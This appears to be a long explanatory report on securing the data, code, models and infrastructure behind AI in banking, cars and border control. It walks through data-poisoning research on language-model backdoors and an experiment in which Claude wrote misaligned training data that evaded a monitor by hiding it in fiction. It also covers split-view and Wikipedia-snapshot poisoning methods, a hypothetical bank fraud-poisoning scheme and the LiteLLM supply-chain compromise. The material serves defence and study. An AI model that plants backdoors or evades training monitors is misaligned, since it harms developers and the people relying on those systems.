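# Trusted data, algorithms, models and infrastructure for AI in banking, cars, border control and identity documents

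## What must be trusted, and how trust is checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems derive their outputs from patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. Banks use them to catch fraudulent payments, carmakers to steer and brake, border police to compare faces, and passport offices to check photographs. In each setting, a wrong output can deprive someone of money, freedom or life, and some people would profit from causing one. These systems depend on four resources: the data they learn from and receive, the algorithms and code that process it, the model that training produces, and the machines and services that run them. Engineers and officials often ask for these resources to be "trusted", but they agree less about what that means, how to check it, and whether it would be enough to make a system reliable.

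### The four resources in a passport gate

An automatic passport gate at an airport uses all four. The traveller lays a passport on a reader, which copies the photograph from the chip inside, while a camera takes a fresh picture. A program finds the face in each picture, crops it and brings both faces to the same size. The model, which is a very large table of numbers known as weights, then converts each face into a list of a few hundred numbers. Write *a* for the list from the passport and *b* for the list from the camera. The program computes how nearly the two lists point in the same direction:

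s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result s is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The gate opens if s reaches a threshold, say 0.6. Letting an impostor through is a false match, and turning away a genuine traveller is a false non-match. Raising the threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more genuine travellers, so somebody has to choose how to balance the two errors.

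Developers set the weights through training. They collect photographs of many thousands of people, labelled by person, and a training program adjusts the weights until photographs of the same person produce similar lists of numbers and photographs of different people produce very different lists.

The gate's data include the training photographs and their labels, as well as the chip photograph and live picture, which are new for each traveller. Its code includes the training program, the libraries that decode images, and the comparison rule with its threshold. An intruder who lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 would let strangers through without changing any photographs or weights. The model is a file that the gate's maker may well have downloaded from another company. The infrastructure includes the camera, the computer in the gate, any rented servers, and the network that delivers updates.

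Other sources divide these resources in much the same way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists models, data, software libraries and cloud infrastructure as the things AI relies on, and the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) lists data, infrastructure, models and applications. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand edition of guidance that cyber agencies from eight countries published in March 2026, adds third-party services. An airport that uses face comparison as an online service still depends on the same four resources, but they are on another organisation's premises.

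### Trusted, trustworthy and valid

In security engineering, a trusted component is one that the system relies on, so the system fails if the component fails. If a border gate's maker bought its training photographs from a broker whom nobody ever examined, those photographs are still trusted, because the gate's errors depend on them. A component is *trustworthy* if evidence shows that it deserves to be relied on. A thoroughly examined model that nobody has installed can be trustworthy without being trusted, because no system relies on it. Designers prefer fewer trusted components, because each one is another way for the system to fail.

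Official documents use the words more loosely. When NCSC-NZ advises organisations to take data from "trusted and reputable providers", it means providers that have earned trust. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with other American agencies and with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The document adopts an intelligence-community definition of data integrity that covers where data came from, what has happened to them since, whether they fit an organisation's business rules, and whether anyone changed them unexpectedly on the way. The definition treats these as one property, although each can fail separately.

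When a supplier sends a folder of face photographs to the gate's maker, the folder has *integrity* if nobody has altered it without authority since a stated moment, such as when the sender packed it. It has *authenticity* if it really came from the stated source. A folder that an impostor packed under the supplier's name can have integrity but lacks authenticity. *Provenance* is the record of the data's origin and of everything done to it since. A folder from the real supplier is authentic, but it has no provenance if the supplier kept no record of where the pictures came from, who resized them, or who decided that two of them show the same woman.

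Data can have a perfectly documented origin and still lack *validity*, which means being right for the purpose. A supplier's records may show, accurately, that a studio photographed adults between 20 and 40 under soft, even light. Those photographs are wrong for a gate that will stand beside a glass wall and serve pensioners and teenagers. It is also possible that a folder of photographs of unknown origin happens to suit the gate very well.

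Thales, a French defence and electronics group that sells AI to critical industries, calls validity the "foremost fundamental principle" in its June 2026 position paper, *Trustworthy AI*. The paper describes a valid system as one that does everything it should and nothing more. It also uses an international standard's definition of reliability, which is consistent intended behaviour and results. The cryptographic checks that follow don't measure validity or reliability.

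### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A widely used method, SHA-256, cuts the file into blocks and mixes them one by one into a running value of 256 bits. The final value is the fingerprint. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", with a capital, begins 185f8db3. A hash is the same length whether the file holds one word or a model of many gigabytes. There are 2^256 possible values, and finding any two files that share one would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

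The gate's operator can therefore download a model, compute its hash, and compare the result with the hash the supplier published. If the two differ, the file has changed. A match shows only that this is the file from which somebody computed the published hash, because an intruder who controls the supplier's website can replace both the model and the hash. Using a hash reduces the problem from protecting a huge file to protecting 64 characters.

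A *digital signature* protects the 64 characters. The signer has a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. In a toy version of the RSA method, the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. If the file's hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power to get 16,384, divides that by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone who receives the file can then raise 16 to the 3rd power to get 4,096 and divide that by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash they computed for themselves. If the file had changed, its hash would no longer be 4 and the check would fail.

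The scheme is secure only while outsiders can't work out the 7. With 33 they can, because 33 is 3 times 11 and the secret can be calculated from those factors. Real keys use numbers of over 600 digits, which no present computer can factor. A large quantum computer could, so NSA recommends newer signature standards that would withstand one. The agencies also want the original dataset signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it, so that the signatures form a provenance record. They suggest keeping that record in a ledger that accepts additions but not deletions. A common way to build such a ledger is to include in each entry the hash of the previous one. A forger who changes an old entry then has to change every later one too, and anyone holding an earlier copy will notice.

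A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed this exact file, but it does not show who the holder is. An impostor can make a pair of keys and publish one of them under the supplier's name. To guard against this, an organisation called a certificate authority checks who owns a public key and signs a *certificate*, a short document that pairs the owner's name with the key. The authority's own key also needs a certificate, usually from a more senior authority.

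The operator's computer checks the signature on the model with the supplier's public key, the supplier's certificate with the authority's key, and the authority's certificate with the senior authority's key. It also checks expiry dates and lists of certificates that an authority has withdrawn. The chain ends at a *root certificate*, which the senior authority signed for itself. Anybody can make a self-signed certificate, so the computer accepts this one only because it appears on a list that came with the operating system. Border computers check the signatures on passport chips through a similar chain, which ends at a key of the issuing country.

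Each certificate confirms only identity, so an incompetent supplier can hold a valid one, as can a supplier whose secret key a thief has recently copied.

A signature can also cover a statement about how something was made or what a machine is running. Such a signed statement is called an *attestation*. Attestations about what a machine is running usually come from a chip in that machine. An attestation for the gate's model might state that the signer's servers produced the weights with hash C from the dataset with hash A, using the training code with hash B. The operator can check the signature and confirm that the delivered file has hash C, but must trust the signer that A and B were really used. Repeating the training would test this, but it is expensive, and two runs often give slightly different weights, which have entirely different hashes.

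NSA advises buyers to consider demanding formal certification that datasets and models are free from known compromised data. Because the certification covers only known compromises, a supplier can sign it without having checked for any.

### Where the checking stops

In working systems, a chain of keys, each verified by the next, ends at a key that no other key verifies. This endpoint is the *root of trust*, the key or component that the other checks depend on but don't verify. The chain has to end somewhere because nobody could finish checking an endless one, and a chain that looped back to an earlier key would leave that key indirectly signing itself.

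A passport gate has several roots of trust, including the list of root certificates and the program that compares hashes, since a doctored version of that program could display "match" every time. A second program can check the first one's signature, but the airport must then trust the second program and the processor it runs on, which came from a factory the airport has never visited. Engineers can make a root small, lock it in tamper-resistant hardware, or require two independent roots to agree. These measures help because one well-guarded key is easier to defend than a thousand files, but people must still accept something on the basis of reputation, contract or law.

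The chain also stops at the other end, where observations are first recorded as data. For example, someone may compare two photographs and label them as showing the same person. Signatures can preserve that label for decades, even if it is wrong. NCSC-NZ similarly notes that hashes and signatures on a dataset verify only that it matches the source, and don't cover what happened to the data before publication. Content credentials attach a signed history to a picture or video, but NSA quotes a caution that the metadata alone can't show whether the content is "true".

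### The precondition thesis

Many public bodies and security firms nonetheless hold that AI can be reliable only if its resources are trusted. For this claim to be informative, "trusted" must mean that the resources deserve to be relied on. Under the definition above, it would mean only that the system relies on them, which is true of every system.

NSA reasons that a model learns how to decide from its data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can steer the decisions. The agencies conclude that the security of AI systems depends on thorough verification of training data, especially because of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to teach a model something. The same reasoning applies to the other resources. Someone who can edit the code can lower the threshold, and someone who controls the gate's computer can open the barrier regardless of the model's output. *Building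 trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), by France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and its international partners, also calls for secure AI "value chains", but with effort in proportion to risk.

"Trust must be engineered, not assumed" is the first lesson in *Building AI systems you can trust*, an August 2025 article by Giesecke+Devrient (G+D) of Munich about work at its subsidiary Veridos. Both companies have a commercial interest in that claim because they sell security technology. G+D makes banknotes, payment cards and the chips that connect phones, and had a turnover of 3.2 billion euros in 2025, according to Mila's *G+D launches AI Hub in Montréal to advance secure AI* (2026). It is investing more than 80 million Canadian dollars in the hub over five years, for AI in cybersecurity, payments and digital identity. G+D's *Embedded security in turbulent times*, which calls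 security the "cornerstone" of everything else, also advertises a payment-fraud detector and an AI platform that runs without an internet connection. Veridos supplies identity cards, passports, driving licences and border control systems, according to the Bundestag's lobby register (2026). Veridos says that G+D owns 60% of it and Bundesdruckerei, the German state's printing company, owns 40%.

The slogan comes from an interested party, but there is research behind it. Veridos and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg took part in a survey of how to measure trustworthiness, and Veridos's head of AI, Letizia Bordoli, is one of its five authors. The survey, *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025), compares existing evaluation frameworks and identifies the dimensions they share. For each dimension, it collects evaluation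 methods from the literature, mainly numerical ones, and assigns them to stages of a model's life so that a developer can see what to measure when. It doesn't test whether systems that score well on these metrics fail less often in service.

G+D's article gives three examples of such metrics, and each can be applied to the gate. Group fairness metrics compare outcomes across demographic groups. If the gate turns away 1 in 100 genuine travellers under 40 and 4 in 100 over 70, the gap is three percentage points. Saliency maps mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the output, and a robustness test changes the picture slightly, perhaps by dimming it, and checks whether the map changes. In a membership inference test, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to tell from the model's outputs whether a given person's photograph was in the training data. If the tester does much better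 than guessing, the model leaks private information.

*Towards a Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy AI in Facial Analysis* (2024), which Schreiner and Kemmerzell wrote before they co-wrote the survey, had already tried combining such measurements. It reports experiments on face-analysis models that merged metrics for several aspects of trustworthiness into overall scores, and it concludes that the approach is workable. However, a merged score can hide a weakness. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.3 for robustness gets the same 0.6 overall as one that scores 0.6 on both, and a border agency would want to know which it was buying. G+D holds that no universal metric exists, and that robustness and accountability may matter most in identity checks.

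Surprisingly little of this concerns origin or integrity. All three sample metrics examine what a finished model does. G+D's opening example also concerns a model's output. By its account, a Wells Fargo credit algorithm gave Black and Latino applicants higher risk scores than white applicants with similar finances because it had learned from decades of discriminatory lending. Nobody had tampered with the records, and they could all have carried valid signatures. Bundesdruckerei's *Trustworthy AI* also starts from the premise that AI must be trustworthy before administrations can use it with confidence. One of its four principles, data security, covers protecting the resources. But its first principle, accuracy, includes a demand that systems rule out false statements, which no check on a file's history could ensure.

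### Two rival views

Measuring a system's behaviour is a common way to check it, though hardly anyone argues for judging a system by its results alone and skipping the paperwork. In *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?*, Poretschkin argues for standardised testing procedures. He leads a team for AI assurance and certification at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. The 2026 revision of the eight-country guidance added advice on testing performance "to verify that ML models behave as expected", according to the change list in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The agencies recommend such tests alongside checks on origin, and tell organisations to validate a model when they retrieve it and to keep monitoring it.

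A traveller cares whether the gate makes mistakes, and a test measures mistakes directly. Suppose testers present 10,000 independent impostor pairs and the gate rejects them all. If its actual false match rate were 3 in 10,000, the probability of rejecting all 10,000 would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, a bound that no certificate provides.

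The figure holds only for pairs like those in the test. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a certain pattern on a pair of glasses. If none of the 10,000 pairs includes those glasses, the test will miss the backdoor. A test also depends on the resources it was meant to replace. Its photographs need correct labels, and someone has to show that the file in the gate is the file that passed. A hash is the natural tool for this.

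Engineers have long built dependable systems from parts they don't fully trust, which a defender of testing can cite against the precondition thesis. NCSC-NZ describes one such method for AI, which is to train several models on different data for the same task and investigate when one disagrees with the rest. This can expose a poisoned dataset without anyone knowing its history. The agencies add that the method is complex, takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is low. It also requires models whose faults are independent and a trusted program to compare them.

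Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, argues that trust is "no longer a prerequisite for using AI" but a result of effective governance. Its paper *Trustworthy & Responsible AI*, published in May 2026 after a workshop with researchers, describes trust as "a managed outcome", not a property of a model or something an inspector can certify once at deployment. According to the paper, an assessment made at launch becomes outdated because operators retrain models, data sources shift, other software gets connected, and a provider behind an online interface may update a system the customer cannot inspect. Bitkom therefore recommends that organisations name an owner for each stage of a system's life, test the whole system from end to end, monitor it in use, and keep earlier versions so they can quickly restore one when something goes wrong. It also recommends "a reasonable level of mistrust"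 towards AI all along the value chain.

The consultancies and technology companies that contributed to the paper, such as KPMG, BCG and IBM, sell help with governance, so this view also has commercial interests behind it. Siddharth Mehrotra, Roel Dobbe and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in an academic review of the proceedings of two AI ethics conferences. They fault research on trustworthy AI for concentrating on technical attributes and overlooking the social setting in which people use the systems.

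The disagreement is partly about the word "trust". Bitkom uses it to mean confidence that an organisation keeps earning, while the security agencies apply it to files and machines. But Bitkom too recommends cryptographic verification of model files and provenance tracking for data. Going back to an earlier version helps only if nobody has tampered with the stored copy. The positions still differ in substance when, for example, an airport is offered a face-matching model with an excellent test record and no documented history. Under a strict reading of the precondition thesis, the airport should decline, because nobody can rule out a backdoor. Someone who judges a model only by its behaviour would install it and watch the error rates. Bitkom's approach would be to question the airport about who would be responsible for the model next year, what they would monitor and how fast they could remove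 it.

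## The 250-document experiment in poisoning training data

An airport that rejects a well-tested model because nobody knows its history is guarding mainly against *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The attacker needs no access to the model, because the developer's own training program builds the backdoor. The seriousness of the threat depends partly on how much of the data an attacker must control. In October 2025, a team led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in London reported that the percentage of the data hardly matters. Researchers had previously expressed the amount needed as a percentage, which was reassuring because even a small percentage of a huge dataset is a great many documents.

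### How the experiment worked

Large language models learn to write by predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers call this first stage of training pretraining. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, to test whether the quantity of clean data mattered when model size stayed the same.

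The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens, which read as gibberish. If the poisoning worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This backdoor is fairly harmless, and the team chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others show up only after further training. They trained 72 models, with three runs of each combination of settings.

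To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results, a measure of how hard text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as unpredictable as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

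The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. An earlier poisoning experiment gave the attacker 0.1% of the data, and the last column below shows how many documents of the same length would make up that share.

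| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents rather than a percentage of the training data, developers do not become safer simply by collecting more text. The attacker's work stays the same, while a larger dataset offers more places to plant a document. One person could write 250 documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents because they learn from fewer examples.

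The pattern also held in two smaller sets of experiments. In one, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In the other, they used *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that follows pretraining and shapes a model for its job, to teach a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar phrase.

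### What the experiment leaves open

Writing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours. A backdoor that made an AI agent send money to a particular account only in certain circumstances might need many more examples, a question Souly and colleagues leave to later work. Many commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights, the largest size tested, and the trend may not stay flat beyond that size.

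The biggest gap is that the team didn't test whether backdoors in their pretrained models survive fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune a language model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and this might remove a backdoor that it picked up earlier. The team describes previous findings as inconclusive. One earlier study found that gibberish backdoors survived such training, but its models had at most 7 billion weights. Another found that backdoors survive more often in larger models, but its researchers had inserted them after pretraining. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison.

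The defender has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before training and the developer can then search both the data and the finished model. Documents that end in random tokens would probably not be hard to find. A bank's fraud detector isn't a language model, so the bank can't treat 250 as its own safety margin. But it can conclude from the experiment that "99.99% of our data are clean" is a weak assurance.

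### How an outsider gets poison into a dataset

The experimenters planted their documents themselves. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had already studied whether a stranger could do so. They examined ten popular image collections, most with hundreds of thousands to billions of items. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the people who compile such collections often publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption or name for each picture. Anyone training a model then downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later.

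Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and then anybody can buy them. The buyer can put a new picture at the old address, and everyone who later downloads the dataset will receive it under the original caption. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and the downloader see different pictures. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 pictures, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. In a simulation on their own computers, replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts, and to make a filter for sexual content flag a chosen picture in over 90%.

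Three of the ten collections were photographs of named people, the kind of data that the maker of a passport gate needs. Between 3.7% and 6.5% of their images were hosted on expired domains. To learn whether people still downloaded these old lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection and answered every request with a "not found" error. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

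Their other attack requires no purchase. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and many developers train on it. The program that makes the snapshot goes through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given page, usually to within about half an hour. A malicious edit made shortly beforehand stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. The researchers conservatively estimate that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would get in.

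At that rate, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits to get the later experiment's 250 poisoned pages into one snapshot. Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks vandals' addresses, so one careless person would probably fail. It would be easier to edit rarely watched articles, or to put up ordinary web pages and wait for a crawler to collect them.

### What a hash for each item can catch

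Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence against the swapped pictures. The compiler hashes each picture when first downloading it and publishes the hash next to the address, and later downloaders throw away any picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops every swap made after the compiler computed the hash. Six of the ten collections now include such hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download program.

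The hash does not protect against a picture that was already poisoned when the compiler first saw it, a false caption or a dishonest compiler. It also matters when the compiler computes the hash. Compiling COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, took nearly a year. On the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of the images for less than $1,000. A compiler who computed the hashes only on that day might have certified the attacker's pictures.

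Publishing hashes also did not always protect the data. One LAION release had hashes of the text of each address and caption but not of the picture itself. Two of the face collections had proper hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection could check them.

The defence rejects many harmless pictures even when everyone uses it properly, because websites often resize, crop and recompress their images. The researchers had kept the original files of a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. When they downloaded the collection again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available, almost all of them presumably harmless. A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep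 most of these. However, attackers can make a poisoned picture that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

### Which step each official measure would stop

The guidance that NSA and its partners published in May 2025 incorporates much of this research. One partner was CISA, the US agency for the cybersecurity of civilian infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review the guidance. The measures are easier to understand alongside the things an attacker might do.

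| Attacker's step | Measure in the guidance | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an expired domain and swap its pictures | A hash for each item, checked at download | Items that were bad when first hashed |
| Edit a public page just before a snapshot | Random snapshot order, or a freeze while reviewers check edits | Subtle edits that reviewers accept |
| Publish poison and wait for a web crawler | Use an item only if many different sites carry it | An attacker with many sites |
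| Alter the developer's stored copy | A signed database that accepts only additions, checked before each training run | Changes by someone with a valid key |
| Sell a poisoned dataset | Certification by the supplier and a search for statistical oddities | Poison that nobody recognises |

Controlled storage means keeping the signed dataset in a database that accepts only additions. If an engineer permanently crops or resizes a picture, the new version goes in as a separate entry with a note of the change. Before every training run, a program verifies the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database. This check will probably catch an intruder who breaks in and relabels a thousand pictures. It won't catch an employee who has permission to relabel them, although the signature on each revision will later show whose key made the change.

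Provenance records are useful mainly at that later stage, since they don't prevent poisoning. A developer who discovers one bad item can use the records to find what else came from the same source and which models were trained on it. Without the records, the developer may have to discard everything.

Poisoned data that an outsider publishes openly is much harder to stop. If a crawler collects a malicious page exactly as its author wrote it, the page has integrity and authenticity, and its provenance record may be complete. NSA acknowledges that there is no trusted original to compare such pages with, and that filtering them is a "best-effort endeavor". It advises organisations that can't do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data until better safeguards exist.

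Souly and colleagues found that more than 20 times as much clean text made no appreciable difference to the effect of the poison. This undermines the agencies' advice, given five months earlier, to add more clean data so that it will "outnumber" a small quantity of poison and the model will forget it. The agencies also suggest that a gradual fall in a model's accuracy probably reflects changes in the world, while an abrupt one points to an attack. That test may detect crude sabotage, but a backdoor need not affect accuracy until someone uses the trigger.

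### Poison that passes the screen

Developers also screen training data by having people or other models look for harmful examples. Two results from late 2026 suggest that this can fail even when the screen works as intended. In one, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model *misaligned*, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers don't want. The data had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it wrote data that looked harmless but still taught the behaviour, mostly by hiding it in fiction and role-play. A real attacker would rarely have such free access to the defender's monitor, and Anthropic has other defences.

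Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can activate poison that was nearly inert by itself. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, in response to requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, so no reader could have found anything wrong with them. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists from requests without that name to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

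The explanation they propose is about contrast. In the poisoned set, the task (continuing lists) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly settles on the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only candidate. They put this into a simple statistical model, in which the share of the behaviour that appears when a user gives the trigger is

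L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for data from the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to change the response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is then 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples from the same task raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but doesn't explain all of them. For instance, very large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

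An experiment with images is closer to what a carmaker does. The researchers took a small network that reads handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all falsely labelled 7. They also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure was 60.5%. The patch caused errors on the digits 0 to 4 with or without these extra pictures, but the extra pictures spread the fault to digits that had not been poisoned.

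The researchers used small models and poison they built themselves. They tested fine-tuning, not pretraining, and unrelated clean data usually had little or no effect. Still, Clarke and colleagues give a good reason to doubt any procedure that inspects one batch of data at a time.

### Buying and collecting data for a bank or a car

Companies often buy data in batches like these. A carmaker might buy labelled road pictures from three suppliers and train a trial model on each delivery. All three trials might look fine, yet the merged set might still contain a backdoor, with one supplier's pictures as the poison and the others' as the contrast. The carmaker would do better to run its trials on the merged set, in the proportions it will actually use. It could also remove anything that distinguishes one supplier's files from another's, such as a watermark or a standard border, because any such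 feature can become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest this kind of clean-up but haven't tested it.

A bank that trains only on its own payment records avoids expired domains and web crawlers, and it can hash and sign every record without losing any. But its customers create those records, and some customers are criminals. A gang could send several hundred payments between its own accounts, each with the same unusual reference text and with suspicious features such as a new device, an odd hour and a foreign recipient. Nobody would dispute the payments, so the bank would label them legitimate. The bank's real fraud cases would look similar but lack the reference, so a fraud detector trained on both might learn that the reference means a payment is safe. The gang could then use the reference when emptying stolen accounts.

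This example is hypothetical, and the number of payments needed is unknown. Every record would be authentic and unaltered. The bank would have the best chance of noticing if it searched its data for small groups of records that share a rare feature and have labels that don't fit the rest of their contents, then had a person investigate how they were labeled.

A company that buys a finished model instead of data relies on whatever data the developer collected, and has no easy way to prove which data the developer used. It can ask the developer when the hashes were computed, who could change the labels, and whether anyone screened the final mixture as well as its parts.

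## The LiteLLM compromise and trust in algorithms and code

A bank with perfectly clean payment records can still get a bad fraud detector if someone has altered the software that trains or runs it. People often call that software "the algorithm", a term that covers three things that can go wrong separately.

### Method, code and program

In the strict sense, an algorithm is a method, a series of steps that someone could in principle carry out on paper. The passport gate's rule for comparing two lists of numbers is an algorithm, and so is SHA-256. Specialists come to trust a method by publishing it and letting others try to break it. Cryptographers have attacked SHA-256 for more than twenty years without producing two different files with the same hash. A secret method gets much less scrutiny.

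Programmers write a method down for a computer as *code*, which can be wrong even when the method is right. If a programmer forgot to divide by ‖a‖ ‖b‖, the gate's scores would depend on how large the numbers in the lists were. Teams look for such mistakes with automatic tests and code review, in which a second programmer reads each change before it goes in.

The computer runs a *program* that other software makes from the code. A compiler translates the code into instructions for a processor, or a build script bundles it into a package for people to download. (When testers rank face recognition "algorithms", they mean a supplier's finished program together with its model.) Users usually receive only the program and assume that it came from the code the reviewers read. They can check this if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that anyone who follows the same instructions with the same code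 gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare its hash with that of the distributed copy.

In March 2026, criminals gave users of an AI library called LiteLLM a false program without touching its code.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free library that lets programs call AI models from many companies in a single way. It often runs on systems that hold the secret keys used to access and pay for those models. Many users get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), LiteLLM is normally installed about 15 to 20 million times a week, often by automated systems.

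The LiteLLM attack began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known security flaws. Many companies run it automatically whenever they build a program. According to *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful access token, a string of characters that works like a password, from the Trivy project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once. In a statement in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua explained that the replacement took a few days, during which someone with a token that still worked could have copied the new credentials.

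On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published a false version of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines it ran on. The group then used stolen credentials to break into other projects. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attacks to dozens of JavaScript packages, then to the security company Checkmarx on 23 March and LiteLLM on 24 March.

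LiteLLM ran Trivy in its *build pipeline*, the automatic sequence that tests, packages and publishes each version. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version, and the false scanner copied the token that authorises uploads to PyPI. The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions stole passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts, databases and AI services. Version 1.82.8 did so even on machines where no program used LiteLLM.

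Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the package overloaded his computer. SOCRadar attributes the overload to a bug in the malicious code. Without the bug, the theft could have gone unnoticed for much longer. PyPI quarantined both versions, which stopped further downloads, and they were gone from the index by 16:00 UTC, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) by Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief.

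According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly, and they did not change the code in the project's public repository. Even a full review of that code on the morning of 24 March would therefore not have revealed the attack.

### Why the exposure figures differ

LiteLLM says the false versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI also counts until the quarantine but gives 2 hours 32 minutes, which contradicts LiteLLM's figure. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, by Xygeni, another security vendor, gives about five and a half hours because it counts until PyPI deleted the files.

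The download count favours PyPI. It recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the false versions. At 20 million installs a week, 40 minutes would normally bring

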